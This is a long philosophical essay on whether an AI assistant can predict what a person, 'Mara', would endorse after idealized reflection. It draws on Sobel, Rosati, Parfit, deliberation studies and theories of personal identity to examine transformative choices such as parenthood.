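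A gradual, deliberate change seems easier to accept as one's own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the philosopher Agnes Callard's example of someone who wants to become a wine connoisseur. At first he has only a dim idea of what he is trying to appreciate, but Callard thinks he can still act rationally on this provisional grasp and improve it as he goes. She thinks becoming a parent is often like this too, because people spend a long time thinking and learning about it beforehand.

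Callard's account might fit Mara well if she set out to become wiser about family life and took each step herself. But she asked the assistant to work out what she *would* endorse, so she will not do the reading, pause at the end of the month or choose whether to continue. The assistant would present its prediction of where all those steps lead, and she would receive that result all at once, however gradual the imagined reflection was.

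### Expecting to change one's mind

Suppose the assistant tells Mara that long reflection would almost certainly weaken her attachment to independence. Should she loosen that attachment now? If the prediction were about a belief, the answer would usually be yes.

Take a factual question, such as whether Mara could keep her present job if she had a child. She has no idea, so her credence (her degree of confidence, on a scale from 0 to 1) is 0.5. She plans to ask a friend in the personnel department who gets such things right four times in five, whichever the answer is. There is an even chance that the friend will say yes, which would raise Mara's credence to 0.8, and an even chance that the friend will say no, which would lower it to 0.2. The average of the credences she might end up with, weighted by their probabilities, is

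0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5,

which is exactly her credence now.

If Mara expected the conversation to leave her at 0.7 on average, she would already have grounds for being at 0.7, and staying at 0.5 until the friend spoke would be incoherent. Whatever the numbers, the same rule holds for anyone whose credences are coherent and who expects only to learn. It does not hold for someone who expects to be drunk. He can foresee that by midnight he will feel sure he is safe to drive, but that gives him no reason to feel sure now. Philosophers call a version of this rule the reflection principle, though "reflection" in that name does not mean long deliberation.

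No such rule applies to intrinsic preferences, which are preferences for things for their own sake. Mara can coherently give independence 9 out of 10 while being certain that she would give it 3 after long reflection. She might even avoid the reflection, as someone who values her faith might avoid clever atheists. Parfit's young Russian similarly foresaw that wealth would change his ideals and condemned the change in advance.

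The difference arises because Mara's present and later credences are estimates of the same thing, whether she would keep her job. The later one rests on more evidence, so by her own present standards she should expect it to be better. Her 9 and her 3 are not obviously estimates of anything. The later figure may rest on more information, but she can accept it all and still reject what her later self makes of it. Preferences for things as means are different, because they follow beliefs. If Mara wants to stay in her city only because she thinks her job depends on it, and she expects to learn that it doesn't, she should already care less about the city.

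This makes foresight a strange test for transformation. Someone who is only learning cannot predict that the evidence will, on average, move her credence in a particular direction, because she would already have moved it. So if the assistant can predict a steady drift in Mara's intrinsic preferences, Mara has some reason to suspect that she is doing more than learning facts. The change would also fail the test of unforeseeability, since she would know roughly where she was heading. It could still trouble her, as it troubled Ullmann-Margalit's man, who knew that children would make him boring.

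The rule applies again if Mara regards her 9 as a guess at the figure she would endorse after thinking it through. The guess is a belief, so if she is sure that the answer would be 3, she ought to revise it to 3 at once. Her instruction to the assistant suggests that she sees her preferences this way, but her protest that the reflected woman "would not be me" suggests otherwise. She has probably never had to choose between these two views, and the choice can't be settled by calculation.

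### Two reading lists

So far the assistant has been predicting a single result, but there may not be one. Reflection is path dependent if its outcome depends on the order in which a person learns or experiences things, even when she eventually learns and experiences them all. Ordinary life is plainly like this. A woman who falls in love with a sailor at twenty and reads the Stoics at forty may come to value different things from a woman who reads the Stoics first. Philosophers who define a person's good by her idealized self often admit that idealized reflection might be path dependent too.

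A toy example shows how it could happen. Suppose Mara's attachment to independence is 50 on a scale from 0 to 100, and she is going to read two long, honest books. One is by a woman who lived alone and argues that independence deserves 90, and the other is by a mother of four who argues that it deserves 10. If a book's figure is within 50 points of Mara's own, she finds the author congenial and her figure moves halfway towards the book's. If it is further away, she finishes the book with interest but her figure stays the same.

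| Order of reading | After the first book | After the second book |
|---|---|---|
| Solitary author, then mother | 70 | 70 (the mother's 10 is 60 points away) |
| Mother, then solitary author | 30 | 30 (the solitary author's 90 is 60 points away) |

Both Maras have read the same two books and know them equally well, but only one would plan a life around her freedom. Telling them that the reading order affected their views may not help, because each can say she was lucky to read the right book first. Averaging the results gives 50, which neither of them endorses.

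Coherent beliefs don't have this problem, because the order of the evidence doesn't affect them. Suppose one piece of evidence is four times as likely if Mara's job is safe as if it isn't, and another is half as likely. Starting from even odds, she multiplies by 4 and by ½ and reaches odds of two to one, a credence of about 0.67, whichever piece she hears about first. With values, all the information together may not determine a single answer. "What I would endorse if I had thought it through" could then have two correct answers, and whoever drew up the reading list, including the assistant, would have picked one of them.

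Someone might object that the toy Mara reasons poorly, since she dismisses a good book because it is far from her own view. Better reflection might also bring the paths together. Add an author who argues for 50, and the two Maras move to 60 and 40. Each is then within 50 points of the book she dismissed, so it can change her view if she reads it again. Real reflection may include many such intermediate views. With enough time and variety, the order of reading might stop mattering, or most orders might at least rule out some of the same kinds of life. Nobody knows whether this would happen, and it probably differs from one value to another.

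Convergence would give Mara's instruction a single answer, but that by itself would not give her a reason to accept it. Everyone who thought for long enough might fall for the same seductive idea, whatever they had read beforehand, and she might reasonably want to avoid that.

### What happens when people deliberate

Researchers have measured the effects of short stretches of deliberation. In a deliberative poll, a method that the political scientist James Fishkin devised, organizers survey a random sample of the public, give them balanced briefing papers, bring them together for moderated discussions and questions to experts, and then survey them again. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu, Diamond and colleagues, 2021) reports on 523 American voters who deliberated this way for four days in 2019, and on a control group of 844 who answered the same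 questions but did not deliberate. Some opinions changed substantially. Among Republican participants, support for requiring undocumented immigrants to return home before applying to live in the country fell from 79 percent to 40 percent.

That is a striking change for a long weekend, but it is a change of opinion about a policy. A voter could change her opinion because she learned something about how immigration works, or met people the policy would affect, and still care about the same things as before.

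In *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?* (2020), the philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer tested whether argument also changes what people do. They divided 1,332 students in four large philosophy classes into two groups. One group read an article on the ethics of eating meat, could watch a related video, and discussed the topic for 50 minutes. The other did the same for charitable giving. Afterwards, 43 percent of the meat group agreed that eating the meat of factory-farmed animals is unethical, compared with 29 percent of the other group. The researchers also obtained 13,642 campus restaurant receipts for 495 of the students. Among purchases of at least $4.99, the share that included meat fell from 52 to 45 percent in the meat group and stayed at 52 percent in the other.

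Less than an hour of discussion, plus some reading, can change what people buy for lunch. This counts against the idea that reflection changes only people's opinions. But the shift was modest and does not show that anyone's core preferences changed. A student who had always disliked cruelty might have bought less meat simply because she had learned how farms treat animals.

To detect a change in values, researchers also need to know how much people's answers vary without anything new to think about. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. The descriptions covered eight features, such as number of dependent children, years on the waiting list and past violent crimes. Each session contained 60 comparisons. Six of these appeared twice in every session, with the order of the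 features and the position of the patients shuffled so that people would not recognize them. The results cover the 404 people who gave valid responses in at least three of the five sessions, held over up to two weeks.

When shown the same comparison again, people changed their answer 6 to 20 percent of the time on average, and more often when the choice was hard. Those who took longer to answer were, if anything, slightly less consistent. Keswani and colleagues also fitted a simple statistical model to each person's choices in each session to estimate how much weight the person gave each feature. Each person's models agreed less as the time between sessions grew, though the correlation was weak (−0.12).

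Some participants came to rely on fewer features as the sessions went on, perhaps because they had worked out what they cared about, or perhaps because they were tired. Others kept shifting the weight they gave to different features. As the paper's title suggests, the choices alone do not show which of these changes were moral development and which were noise. The study also gave participants no arguments to consider, so it measures how steady their moral preferences are under repetition, not what reflection does to them. For Mara, this is a reason to be wary of before-and-after comparisons, since a person who gives a different answer after a month of thought might have given a different answer anyway. A control group can account for this when comparing averages, but not for a single person like Mara.

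Reflection may also sometimes create preferences where there were none. Blair, Larson and Law (2025) argue in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* that people facing an unfamiliar question often construct their preferences as they think about it. They built a system in which a language model discusses examples with a user, guesses which features the user cares about and suggests others to consider. In one study, 21 participants judged whether a simulated agent picking apples among its neighbors was behaving respectfully, and in another, 9 judged what a self-driving car should do in moral dilemmas. The system used the record of these discussions to predict people's later judgments, and its predictions were 9 to 12 percent more accurate than those of a version without the reflective dialogue.

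The dialogue may have helped people form clearer preferences, or it may just have given the system more information. Either way, presumably few participants had settled views about respectful apple picking for reflection to replace, whereas Mara has prized her independence for years.

These studies are very far from the idealized case. A thousand years of reflection at eight hours a day is 2.92 million hours, about 3.5 million times as long as the discussion in the meat study. Scaling up their results would be a mistake, since the effects of argument might fade, level off after the first few weeks, or compound like the one percent a month. The idealized self also has all the relevant information and makes no reasoning mistakes, and no participant in these studies came close to that.

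A university education is the longest course of organized reflection that many people go through, but it is a poor test of how reflection changes a person. Most students are at an age when, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people are still changing a great deal before their preferences settle. They also gain new friends and prospects along with new arguments. The entry reports the philosopher Jennifer Morton's concern that students who arrive at elite universities with no wish to protect elite privileges may, by graduation, belong to the elite and want to protect its interests. If a graduate's values have changed, it is hard to tell how much of the change came from studying and how much from the people around them.

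## Can one advisor appreciate all the lives a person might lead?

Philosophers have expected an idealized self to know what every life open to a person would be like. If Paul is right that people can learn some things only through experience, the idealized self will have to live those lives instead of reading about them. Some of those lives will transform her, so she will go through several transformations before she gives any advice.

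Suppose Mara will face twenty yes-or-no decisions as large as whether to have a child, and each combination of answers leads to a different life. That gives 2²⁰ possible lives, a little over a million. Living them all, at fifty years each, would take the idealized Mara about 52 million years. The thirty-two years that made Mara who she is would then be less than a millionth of her idealized self's experience.

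Between 1988 and 1995 David Velleman, David Sobel, Connie Rosati and Don Loeb all published doubts about such an advisor. Sobel later explained that they all took the point of idealizing to be what Sidgwick called a "perfect forecast" of each option, and could not see how one person could have one for all her options. Sobel's example is a first kiss. A woman might have had her first kiss with any number of people, but once she has had it, she can no longer find out what a first kiss with someone else would have been like.

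### Sobel's argument

Sobel's *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) discusses theories on which a person's good depends on what she would want if she knew everything relevant about her options.

1. If an idealized self's preferences determine what is good for a person, the idealized self must judge every life open to that person accurately.
2. Nobody can judge some lives accurately without having lived them.
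3. Living one life can leave a person unable to experience another as she otherwise would have.
4. The idealized self must therefore live the lives either with her memories of the earlier ones or without them.
5. If she keeps the memories, they change what the later lives are like. If she loses them and regains them at the end, they change how she judges.
6. So no idealized self can judge every life accurately.

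An advisor who keeps her memories follows the serial model. Campbell (2006) points out in *Phenomenal Well-Being* that someone who lived many lives that included 1963 would feel the full shock of President Kennedy's assassination only in the first of them. The effect could be much worse for Mara. Suppose the idealized Mara raises a daughter and then starts again at thirty-two as a hermit. Even if she does everything the hermit would do, she will miss a child the hermit never had. If her memories make her go home after a month, she will not have lived the hermit's life.

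Living a life may not be the best way to judge it. In a comment on the article by Muehlhauser and crazy88, Yudkowsky observes that if he were a heroin addict, he would think heroin a great idea, and he does not want an AI to count that as a reason to give him heroin. His example shows that living a life can spoil a person's judgment of it, but not that people who haven't lived it judge any better. Among other things, Mara would like to know whether parenthood is more like learning something or more like acquiring an addiction.

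### Mara the parent and Mara the hermit

Sobel thinks the most plausible way for an advisor to gain the experience she needs is the amnesia model, in which she forgets each life before starting the next and remembers them all at the end. With just two of Mara's possible lives, the idealized Mara first lives from thirty-two to eighty-two as the mother of a daughter. She then forgets those fifty years, becomes thirty-two again, and lives to eighty-two as a hermit. Finally, she remembers both lives and has to advise the actual Mara.

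This time she has lived each life as the person in it would have, but she may react differently when she remembers it. The hermit loved the silence of her winters, but the woman remembering them also remembers a daughter, and may find the same silence desolate. Or she may look back on the years of motherhood with a hermit's taste for quiet and wonder how she stood the noise. Either way, she is reacting to a life from a standpoint she did not have while living it. Sobel worries that this standpoint could be so different that she could not judge the lives adequately, even though she had lived them both.

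Beaulieu defends full information accounts against Rosati in the thesis *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, arguing that enough memory can let someone appreciate differing viewpoints. Ordinary life partly supports this. A grown man can vividly remember why a den in the woods mattered to him at nine, and still see its appeal, without wanting to spend Saturday in it. Similarly, the idealized Mara might remember the hermit's contentment perfectly and still have to decide how much it is worth, using whatever values she has when she wakes.

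Sobel also suggests that the process might drive the advisor insane. The advisor might be able to bear the memories of two lives, but not those of a million lives returning at once. Stipulating that the idealized self is sane as well as informed may not help, because anyone who could go through all this and stay sane may be too unlike Mara to serve as a standard for Mara's good.

*Full-Information Theories of Individual Good* (Loeb 1995) raises similar worries about psychology. Learning enough could take many lifetimes, and repeating experiences could leave the advisor bored, bitter or indifferent. Defenders can answer that the advisor is an ideal, so it does not matter that no human being could become one. Loeb replies that such an advisor would apparently have to break the laws of psychology. But these laws describe minds like ours, and nothing in physics obviously rules out a mind that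 could absorb far more. Velleman raises a harder problem. There may be many ways of altering Mara so that she could know everything, and each might leave her with different desires. If so, "what Mara would want if she knew everything" has no definite meaning until someone chooses the alteration.

### Too many voices, and one harsh verdict

Even if every advisor were sane and had a perfect memory, idealizing Mara at different ages may produce advisors who disagree, because her outlook at thirty-two will probably differ from her outlook at fifty. Sobel calls this the problem of too many voices. Picking one age looks arbitrary, and combining the advice requires comparing how strongly selves with different values want things, which is as hard as comparing the desires of different people. Campbell notes that appealing to the end of life, as the only point from which people can judge a life properly,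 makes matters worse, because a person has an enormous number of possible last days and each would supply another advisor.

Sobel's remaining objection is that the idealized self might conclude that the actual person would be better off dead. The idealized Mara has known perfection, or something close to it, and might see an ordinary life as we would see our own lives after severe brain damage. Her conclusion would not always be wrong, since death may sometimes be good for a person. But Sobel worries that she would reach it because of the contrast with her own condition, however good the actual life was.

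Yudkowsky connects this to a finding in behavioral economics that people typically feel a loss about 2 to 2.5 times as strongly as an equal gain. On a scale where 0 is a life no better than death, the idealized Mara's life might be worth 100 and the actual Mara's 50, which is still well worth living. But if the idealized Mara sees the actual life as a drop of 50 from her own level, and counts the drop at 2.5 times its size, she subtracts 125 from 100 and rates that life at −25, which is worse than death.

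Yudkowsky's remedy is to have the extrapolated self value outcomes directly, instead of as gains or losses relative to its own situation, and to give it an accurate model of how the actual person would experience them. This would correct the calculation here. But if the idealized Mara had come to care only about things the actual Mara's life lacks, such as advanced mathematics, she would rate that life near zero even without a bias against losses.

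### A character to choose from

In *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, Rosati (1995) argues that an advisor's wishes must connect with what the person herself cares about. She also argues that the idea of an advisor who fully appreciates very different lives is incoherent. Norlin's review of the paper illustrates this second argument by comparing two choices. Someone choosing between licorice and peach ice cream keeps the same tastes whichever she eats. But someone deciding whether to become attentive to other people's feelings or to live in "resolute obtuseness" is also deciding which of her sensibilities will grow and which will wither. A normal person can fully appreciate either life only if she is already a certain sort of person.

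Mara's two lives are like this, since the parent delights in being needed by her daughter and the hermit delights in being needed by nobody. If the idealized Mara keeps her present love of independence, she may never fully feel the parent's delight. To feel each delight as fully as the woman who lives that life, she would have to be able to take on either character completely. Rosati doubts that someone who could do that would have a character of her own on which to base a preference between the two lives.

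Campbell answers with a starker example, in which the same man becomes either a sadist or a philanthropist. He concedes that no advisor could fully appreciate both lives at the same moment, but the same is true of chocolate and strawberry ice cream, which people compare without difficulty. He also argues that the advisor does have a standpoint, because she has lived through these lives herself, just as we have lived through last summer and last winter.

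This works well for what Campbell wants to compare, which is how satisfying each life felt. The idealized Mara could remember that as she moved from one life to the next. A preference between the lives is harder to retain, because it may depend on which life she has just left. She might find that the hermit was slightly more content and still not know whether she would want anyone to live that life.

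People do sometimes choose between futures that would give them different characters, but they do so with the character they already have and an imperfect grasp of at least one of the futures. Rosati's argument therefore counts against combining *full* appreciation with a settled character. Norlin thinks it shows even less, only that trying to imagine such an advisor leads to vexing problems. That seems slightly too generous to the advisor. A theory that defines Mara's good by the advisor's preference leaves out the part that matters if nobody can say what would make the advisor prefer one life.

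### Asking the advisor to know less

Several of these difficulties would disappear if the advisor did not have to know everything. Mark Murphy (1999), in *The Simple Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, remarks that a theory with a more modest information requirement might escape the criticisms of Sobel and Rosati. Norlin similarly suggests that "full information" could mean everything the person is *capable* of knowing. Rosati might even accept this, because she writes of "ordinary optimal conditions", in which a person is free of emotional distress and aware of the information available to her.

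Some well-known theories require less. According to Sobel, Bernard Williams required only that a person have no false beliefs, and David Lewis required an accurate imagination but not knowledge of every truth. A modestly idealized Mara might know what parenthood would do to her income, understand the research on parents' satisfaction, and have spent a few weekends looking after a friend's baby. She would not have lived a million lives or had amnesia, and her family would easily recognize her.

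But she would not know what having her own child is like, which is what made Mara's choice difficult. Sobel accepts that an idealization loses its best justification if it cannot guarantee an accurate forecast. Any cutoff also needs a reason. Loeb considers limiting the advisor to the science of the person's own day, but objects that the person's good would then depend implausibly on when she lived. For example, a food that is slowly poisoning her is bad for her even if chemists have not yet discovered that it is poisonous.

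These problems are serious for a definition of Mara's good but much less serious for an assistant trying to find out what her good is. Correcting three of her false beliefs is worth doing even if a fourth remains. Unlike a definition, the assistant could also tell her which part of the forecast is missing.

### Two lives at a time

The advisor's task also becomes easier if she compares lives roughly and in pairs. In Campbell's version, she lives two lives under amnesia, as often as she likes, and says which was more satisfying. A life scores two points for a win, one for a comparison too close to call, and none for a loss. Lives are then ranked by their total points.

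The points system can handle close comparisons. Suppose she cannot tell which of lives X and Y is more satisfying, or which of Y and Z is, but is sure that X is more satisfying than Z. If she treated "too close to call" as "equal", X would have to equal Z, which she knows is false. Under the points system, X gets 1 + 2 = 3 points, Y gets 1 + 1 = 2, and Z gets 1 + 0 = 1, so X correctly ranks above Z.

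Mara's million lives would need about 550 billion comparisons, which sounds like exactly what Loeb feared. Campbell replies that under amnesia every repetition is like the first, so the advisor cannot grow bored with a life while living it. He also doesn't expect the problem of too many voices, because how satisfying a life felt is a fact about that life, and any competent advisor who lived it should give the same report, whatever her own age or values. He admits that the problem would return if there were no such fact, and that he knows of no adequate solution.

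Mara asked for a plan she would endorse, but Campbell explicitly ranks lives by how they feel from the inside, not by how good they are overall. The most satisfying life open to someone might be a serial killer's, and he hopes that most people's idealized selves would not want it for them. Mara, too, might endorse a harder life over a more contented one. If the advisors report what they endorse instead of what they felt, Campbell's reason for expecting them to agree no longer applies.

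Sobel has since become more hopeful about pairwise comparison. In a postscript to the 1994 article, published in the 2016 book that reprints it, he says that subjectivism may not require anyone to bring all her possible lives together in one mind. A series of comparisons between pairs might be enough, even if the advisor never compares every life with every other. Or the advisor might not need to compare lives at all. The measure of how good a life is for the person living it could be how far it satisfies her preferences, expressed as a figure such as 74 percent.

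Bramble, in a review of *From Valuing to Value*, considers Sobel's original argument the most serious objection to subjectivism in thirty years and is not persuaded by the postscript. He doubts that pairwise comparisons could yield a reasonably detailed ranking. He also asks how a person's preferences about her own life could carry authority if she knows little about the other lives she might have led. Comparing lives by the percentage of preferences satisfied could also rank one life higher only because the person living it wants less. If motherhood satisfied 74 percent of the parent's preferences and the cabin satisfied 90 percent of the hermit's, the hermit's life would rank higher.

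### A parliament of Maras

Muehlhauser and crazy88 think that Sobel's objections also threaten attempts to work out one person's extrapolated volition, the individual counterpart of the coherent extrapolated volition that Yudkowsky proposed for humanity. They suggest dividing the work among many advisors. A computer would simulate many versions of the person, starting from different ages and developing along different paths. Some of these versions would then form a parliament, an idea adapted from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and would vote and trade with one another over what the person should do.

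In Mara's parliament, one member has raised a daughter and another has spent decades in the cabin. Neither has lived the other's life, so no member has to forget anything or cope with a flood of returning memories. This avoids the objections about distortion and madness. Rosati's chameleon objection doesn't apply either, because each member has an ordinary settled character.

The parliament handles the problem of too many voices by having them vote. Muehlhauser and crazy88 accept that a vote may not be what *makes* something good for a person, but say they would feel better informed about their values if they knew how their own parliaments had voted. Yudkowsky also likes the idea mainly as a procedure. Telling an AI to pursue a person's true good is like telling a chess program to make "good moves". The advice is sound, but a programmer can't turn it into code.

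Votes can still fail to produce an answer. For example, three members might rank parenthood, the cabin and a demanding career in the city as follows.

| Member | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | Parenthood | Career | Cabin |
| Careerist | Career | Cabin | Parenthood |
| Hermit | Cabin | Parenthood | Career |

Parenthood beats the career by two votes to one, the career beats the cabin, and the cabin beats parenthood. Trading votes might break this cycle if the careerist cared little about this vote and wanted support on another. But trades depend on how strongly each member wants things, so the problem of comparing desires across different selves remains.

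Muehlhauser and crazy88 acknowledge other problems. No member can compare her life with all the others, so each may value parts of it too highly or too little. Simulating the members accurately might also create beings to whom the programmers have moral obligations. Someone also has to choose the parliament's members. If most of the paths open to a person would drive her mad, most members chosen at random would be mad.

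Filtering out the mad would be easy to defend, but the way the assistant counts the remaining paths could decide the vote by itself. If it treats motherhood with one, two or three children as three paths and the cabin as one, parents outnumber hermits three to one. If it also separates cabins by the sea, in the forest and in the mountains, there are as many hermits as parents, even though Mara's values haven't changed.

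The members might also still judge that Mara would be better off dead. Muehlhauser and crazy88 say this objection plausibly remains, since members who have developed far enough could still despise an ordinary life. Its strength surely depends on who the members are. A Mara who has merely spent fifty years in a cabin has little reason to look down on the woman she was at thirty-two, but one who has developed for a thousand years might. Less idealized members would be less likely to make this judgment, but they would also know less.

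### Impossible or only imprecise?

Sobel's argument depends on requiring that the advisor never misjudge a life. If some error is allowed, a little distortion from returning memories is no special problem, because every method of judging what is good for people has some error. A theory of a person's good also doesn't have to rank every pair of lives, just as we can keep the concept of baldness even though some people are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald.

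These arguments make it very doubtful that one human-like mind could fully appreciate every life and still have a character of its own on which to base a choice. That is a problem for theories that define a person's good by such a mind's preferences, although Sobel still thought in 2009, after the criticisms, that informed-desire theories were the most plausible available. The arguments do not show that an idealized self can tell us nothing, so for an assistant that needs only evidence, the remaining problem is that the evidence is imprecise.

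However, the advisor's judgment is least reliable when it is most needed, which is when the lives would make her into different people. An advisor comparing two jobs in the same city would keep much the same values in both, so it would hardly matter whether she remembered one while doing the other. Mara's assistant might therefore learn with some confidence which neighborhood would suit her if she had a child, but very little about whether to have one.

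More computing power would help only with some of this. If the idealized Mara's comparisons are noisy measurements of a settled preference, repeating them will bring the average closer to that preference. But if she favors parenthood whenever she has lived as a parent last, and the cabin whenever she has lived as a hermit last, another million simulated lives would measure the effect of the order more exactly without bringing the assistant any closer to a recommendation.

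## Is the idealized self the same person?

An advisor's judgment is least reliable about lives that would make Mara a different person. People usually use that phrase loosely, but if the woman at the end of the reflection were literally a different person, the assistant would be taking its instructions from someone other than Mara. Whether she could literally be a different person depends on what makes someone the same person over time, and on whether there is anyone at the end of the reflection at all.

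### A later Mara and an imagined one

Suppose Mara saves some money, leaves her job and spends ten years reading, arguing and staying with all kinds of families. We can then ask whether she is the same person at forty-two as she was when she began, which is an ordinary question about personal identity over time.

Mara asked only for a prediction of where such reflection would lead, so nobody actually reflects, and there is no second woman for her to be identical with. We can still ask whether the person who came out of the reflection would have been Mara, if Mara had gone through it. Similarly, if Mara says she would have been happier had she gone to sea at eighteen, she is talking about herself, even though she never went. Theories of identity can be applied to the imagined reflection just as they would be to a real one.

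The way someone describes the imagined history can settle part of the answer in advance. "Suppose Mara reflects for a thousand years" is about Mara throughout, while "Suppose there were a perfectly informed woman who shared Mara's starting values" probably describes somebody else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a stranger possibility, that a person could have been someone else. Martin Glazier defends a version of this, though many philosophers dismiss it as absurd. From Mara's own perspective, she could not fail to be Mara. But everyone's perspective is possible, so in another sense the world might have centered on someone else. In that sense Mara might have been the perfectly informed woman, but she might equally have been Napoleon, so this gives the assistant no reason to consult either.

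A simulation would be a different case. If it were detailed enough to have experiences, someone running on a computer would actually go through the reflection while Mara carried on with her own life.

### The same animal

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity and Ethics* (2005) describes a biological view, also called animalism, on which each of us is a human organism and lasts as long as that organism does. On this view, psychological similarity is irrelevant to identity, so Mara was once a fetus and would still be Mara in a permanent vegetative state.

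On this view, ten years of reading could not make Mara numerically a different person, whatever she came to think of independence. A thousand years could not either, if her body lasted that long. A simulated Mara would not be Mara, even with all of Mara's memories and opinions, because the simulation is not an organism.

The usual objection to the biological view is an imagined transplant. Surgeons move Mara's cerebrum into another body, and her old body goes on breathing. The patient who wakes up remembers Mara's childhood and wants to carry out Mara's plans. Most people think that this patient is Mara, but the biological view implies that Mara is the breathing body she left behind and that the patient is mistaken about who she is. David DeGrazia, who defends the view, admits that this case is a problem for it, but answers that body and mind are rarely separated in the world as we know it.

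That answer applies to the Mara who actually spends ten years reading. But it would hardly reassure her about the woman she might become, because she already expects to keep the same body.

### Overlapping links

Many philosophers think that personal identity depends on the mind. John Locke held that a person now is the same as a person in the past if she can remember that person's experiences. Thomas Reid objected with the story of a general who, at eighty, remembers capturing an enemy standard as an officer of forty. At forty, he remembered stealing apples at ten, but he has since forgotten it. By Locke's test, the general is the same person as the officer, and the officer is the same person as the boy, but the general is not the same person as the boy. This is impossible, because if A is B and B is C, then A must be C.

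Later philosophers repaired the test by allowing chains of psychological relations. Parfit (1973) calls some of these relations "direct", such as the relation between an experience and the memory of it, or between an intention and the act that carries it out. Connectedness means that particular direct relations hold, and continuity means that a chain of them holds. If Mara has forgotten a certain Tuesday, no memory connects her to it, but she still has continuity of memory with it if on every day since then she remembered the day before. As Parfit defines continuity, it does not come in degrees, unlike connectedness.

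Direct psychological connections include memories, beliefs, aims and character traits. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) calls connectedness strong if the number of these connections is at least half the number that hold from one day to the next in almost everyone's life. On the psychological view of identity, a later person is Mara if an overlapping chain of strong connectedness links Mara to her and to nobody else.

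Suppose 1,000 direct connections normally hold between Mara on one day and Mara on the next. She then goes through stages of reflection, each of which breaks a tenth of the connections that still lead back to the original Mara. She also forms new memories and plans, so each stage shares 900 connections with the one before it.

| Stage | Connections with the previous stage | Connections with the original Mara |
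|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | 900 |
| 2 | 900 | 810 |
| 3 | 900 | 729 |
| 5 | 900 | 590 |
| 7 | 900 | 478 |
| 20 | 900 | 122 |

After seven stages, 0.9⁷, or about 48 percent, of the original connections remain, so Mara at the seventh stage is no longer strongly connected to the original Mara, though each stage is strongly connected to the next. On the psychological view she is still numerically the same person, because the chain of strong connections is unbroken. This holds even at the forty-fourth stage, when fewer than ten of the original 1,000 connections remain.

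These figures assume that psychological connections can be counted, that they all matter equally, that each stage breaks the same proportion of them at random, and that none ever returns. Real reflection might leave some of them intact. If 300 of the 1,000 belonged to a core that reflection never changed, the Mara of the seventh stage would keep about 635. She would not fall below half until the twelfth stage, and never below 300. But the hundred connections that concern independence might matter more to Mara than four hundred memories of traveling to work. Nobody has counted anyone's connections, and it is hard to know what would count as one. Even without exact figures, though, each stage can closely resemble the one before it while the first and last stages have very little in common.

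The psychological view also makes identity depend on speed. If Mara went through the whole change overnight, she would wake with 478 of her 1,000 connections, which is less than half, so the chain would break and she would no longer exist. She would survive the same change if it took seven years. If the reflection is only imagined, the assistant could turn a stranger into Mara by describing more of the steps in between, and it would be odd if anything important depended on how many steps it described.

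Parfit would agree. He asks us to imagine a club that stops meeting. Years later, some of its members start a club with the same name and the same rules. If no rule settles whether it is the same club, the question has no answer, even though we may know everything that happened. Parfit calls such questions empty. He thinks that "Am I about to die?" can also be empty when connectedness is much reduced, though he admits that this is hard to believe about oneself. In his view, what fundamentally matters is psychological connectedness or continuity, whatever causes it, rather than identity. If he is right, once the assistant had told Mara which memories, values and plans would last, there might be nothing more to discover about whether the woman was her.

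### A fact beyond body and mind

Many people will feel that there must be something more to discover beyond the continuity of a person's body and mind. They may believe that a person is a separate thing, such as a soul. Or they may hold what Parfit calls the Further Fact View, which denies that there is such a separate thing but still treats identity as a fact beyond that continuity. The eighteenth-century bishop Joseph Butler similarly argued that memory can show who someone is but cannot make her that person, since she can only remember experiences that were already hers.

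If being the same person means having the same soul, Mara could lose every value she has and still be Mara, and someone else could match her in every other detail without being her. The assistant couldn't settle whether Mara and her idealized self are the same person by comparing their opinions. Most people who believe in souls would presumably say that Mara keeps hers through ten years of reading, as she would through any other ten years.

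So on all these views, the woman who really spent ten years reading can be numerically the same person as Mara even if she no longer cares about independence.

### Two Maras at once

Reflection may lead Mara to more than one idealized self. In the toy example of the two reading lists, her attachment to independence ended at either 70 or 30, depending on which book she read first. Suppose the assistant simulates both versions, and each is psychologically continuous with the original Mara. They cannot both be numerically identical with her, because they would then be identical with each other, and only one of them is planning a life of freedom.

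This is why the psychological view requires that the chain lead to nobody else, so if there are two equally good candidates, neither is Mara. But each simulated woman has the same memories and values whether or not the assistant runs the other simulation. If Mara had reason to care about the first woman, it is hard to see why starting a second program should remove that reason. Cases like this are among Parfit's main grounds for denying that identity is what matters.

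David Lewis tried to show that identity and what matters in survival coincide by saying that there were two people all along, who shared their early life as two roads can share a stretch of tarmac. On this account, the assistant has had two principals since Mara first asked it to book a flight. Parfit replies that this still fails, because the relation that matters also holds between each person's early life and the other's later life.

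The contradiction disappears if the versions are only hypothetical. Mara might have become a sailor or a nurse, and either would have been Mara, because only one of them would have existed. The same is true of the readers who ended at 70 and 30. But then the assistant cannot use identity to choose between them, since each has an equal claim to be the woman Mara would have become.

In Sobel's amnesia model, the idealized Mara lives as a mother, forgets that life, and then starts again as a hermit. A single animal lives both lives, but the hermit has no memory of being a mother and continues psychologically from Mara at thirty-two. Psychologically, then, the two lives branch, even though one comes after the other.

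### Replaced, or only changed?

Some writers on transformative experience describe the change as if the person considering it ceases to exist, in some literal sense, and the transformed person takes her place. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that this is sometimes called the replacement model. Its defenders would have to say which features she cannot survive losing.

Parfit's young Russian talks this way. He intends to give his estates to the peasants, and he signs a document that will do so unless his wife agrees to revoke it. He makes her promise to refuse even if he asks her himself, because the man asking would only be his corrupted later self. If he does ask, she will have to decide whether she is acting for the younger man or the older one, though others will see one person. Mara has done the reverse by telling her agent in advance to side with her later self. The Russian's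 request does little to support the replacement model, since he would still owe his debts after losing his ideals.

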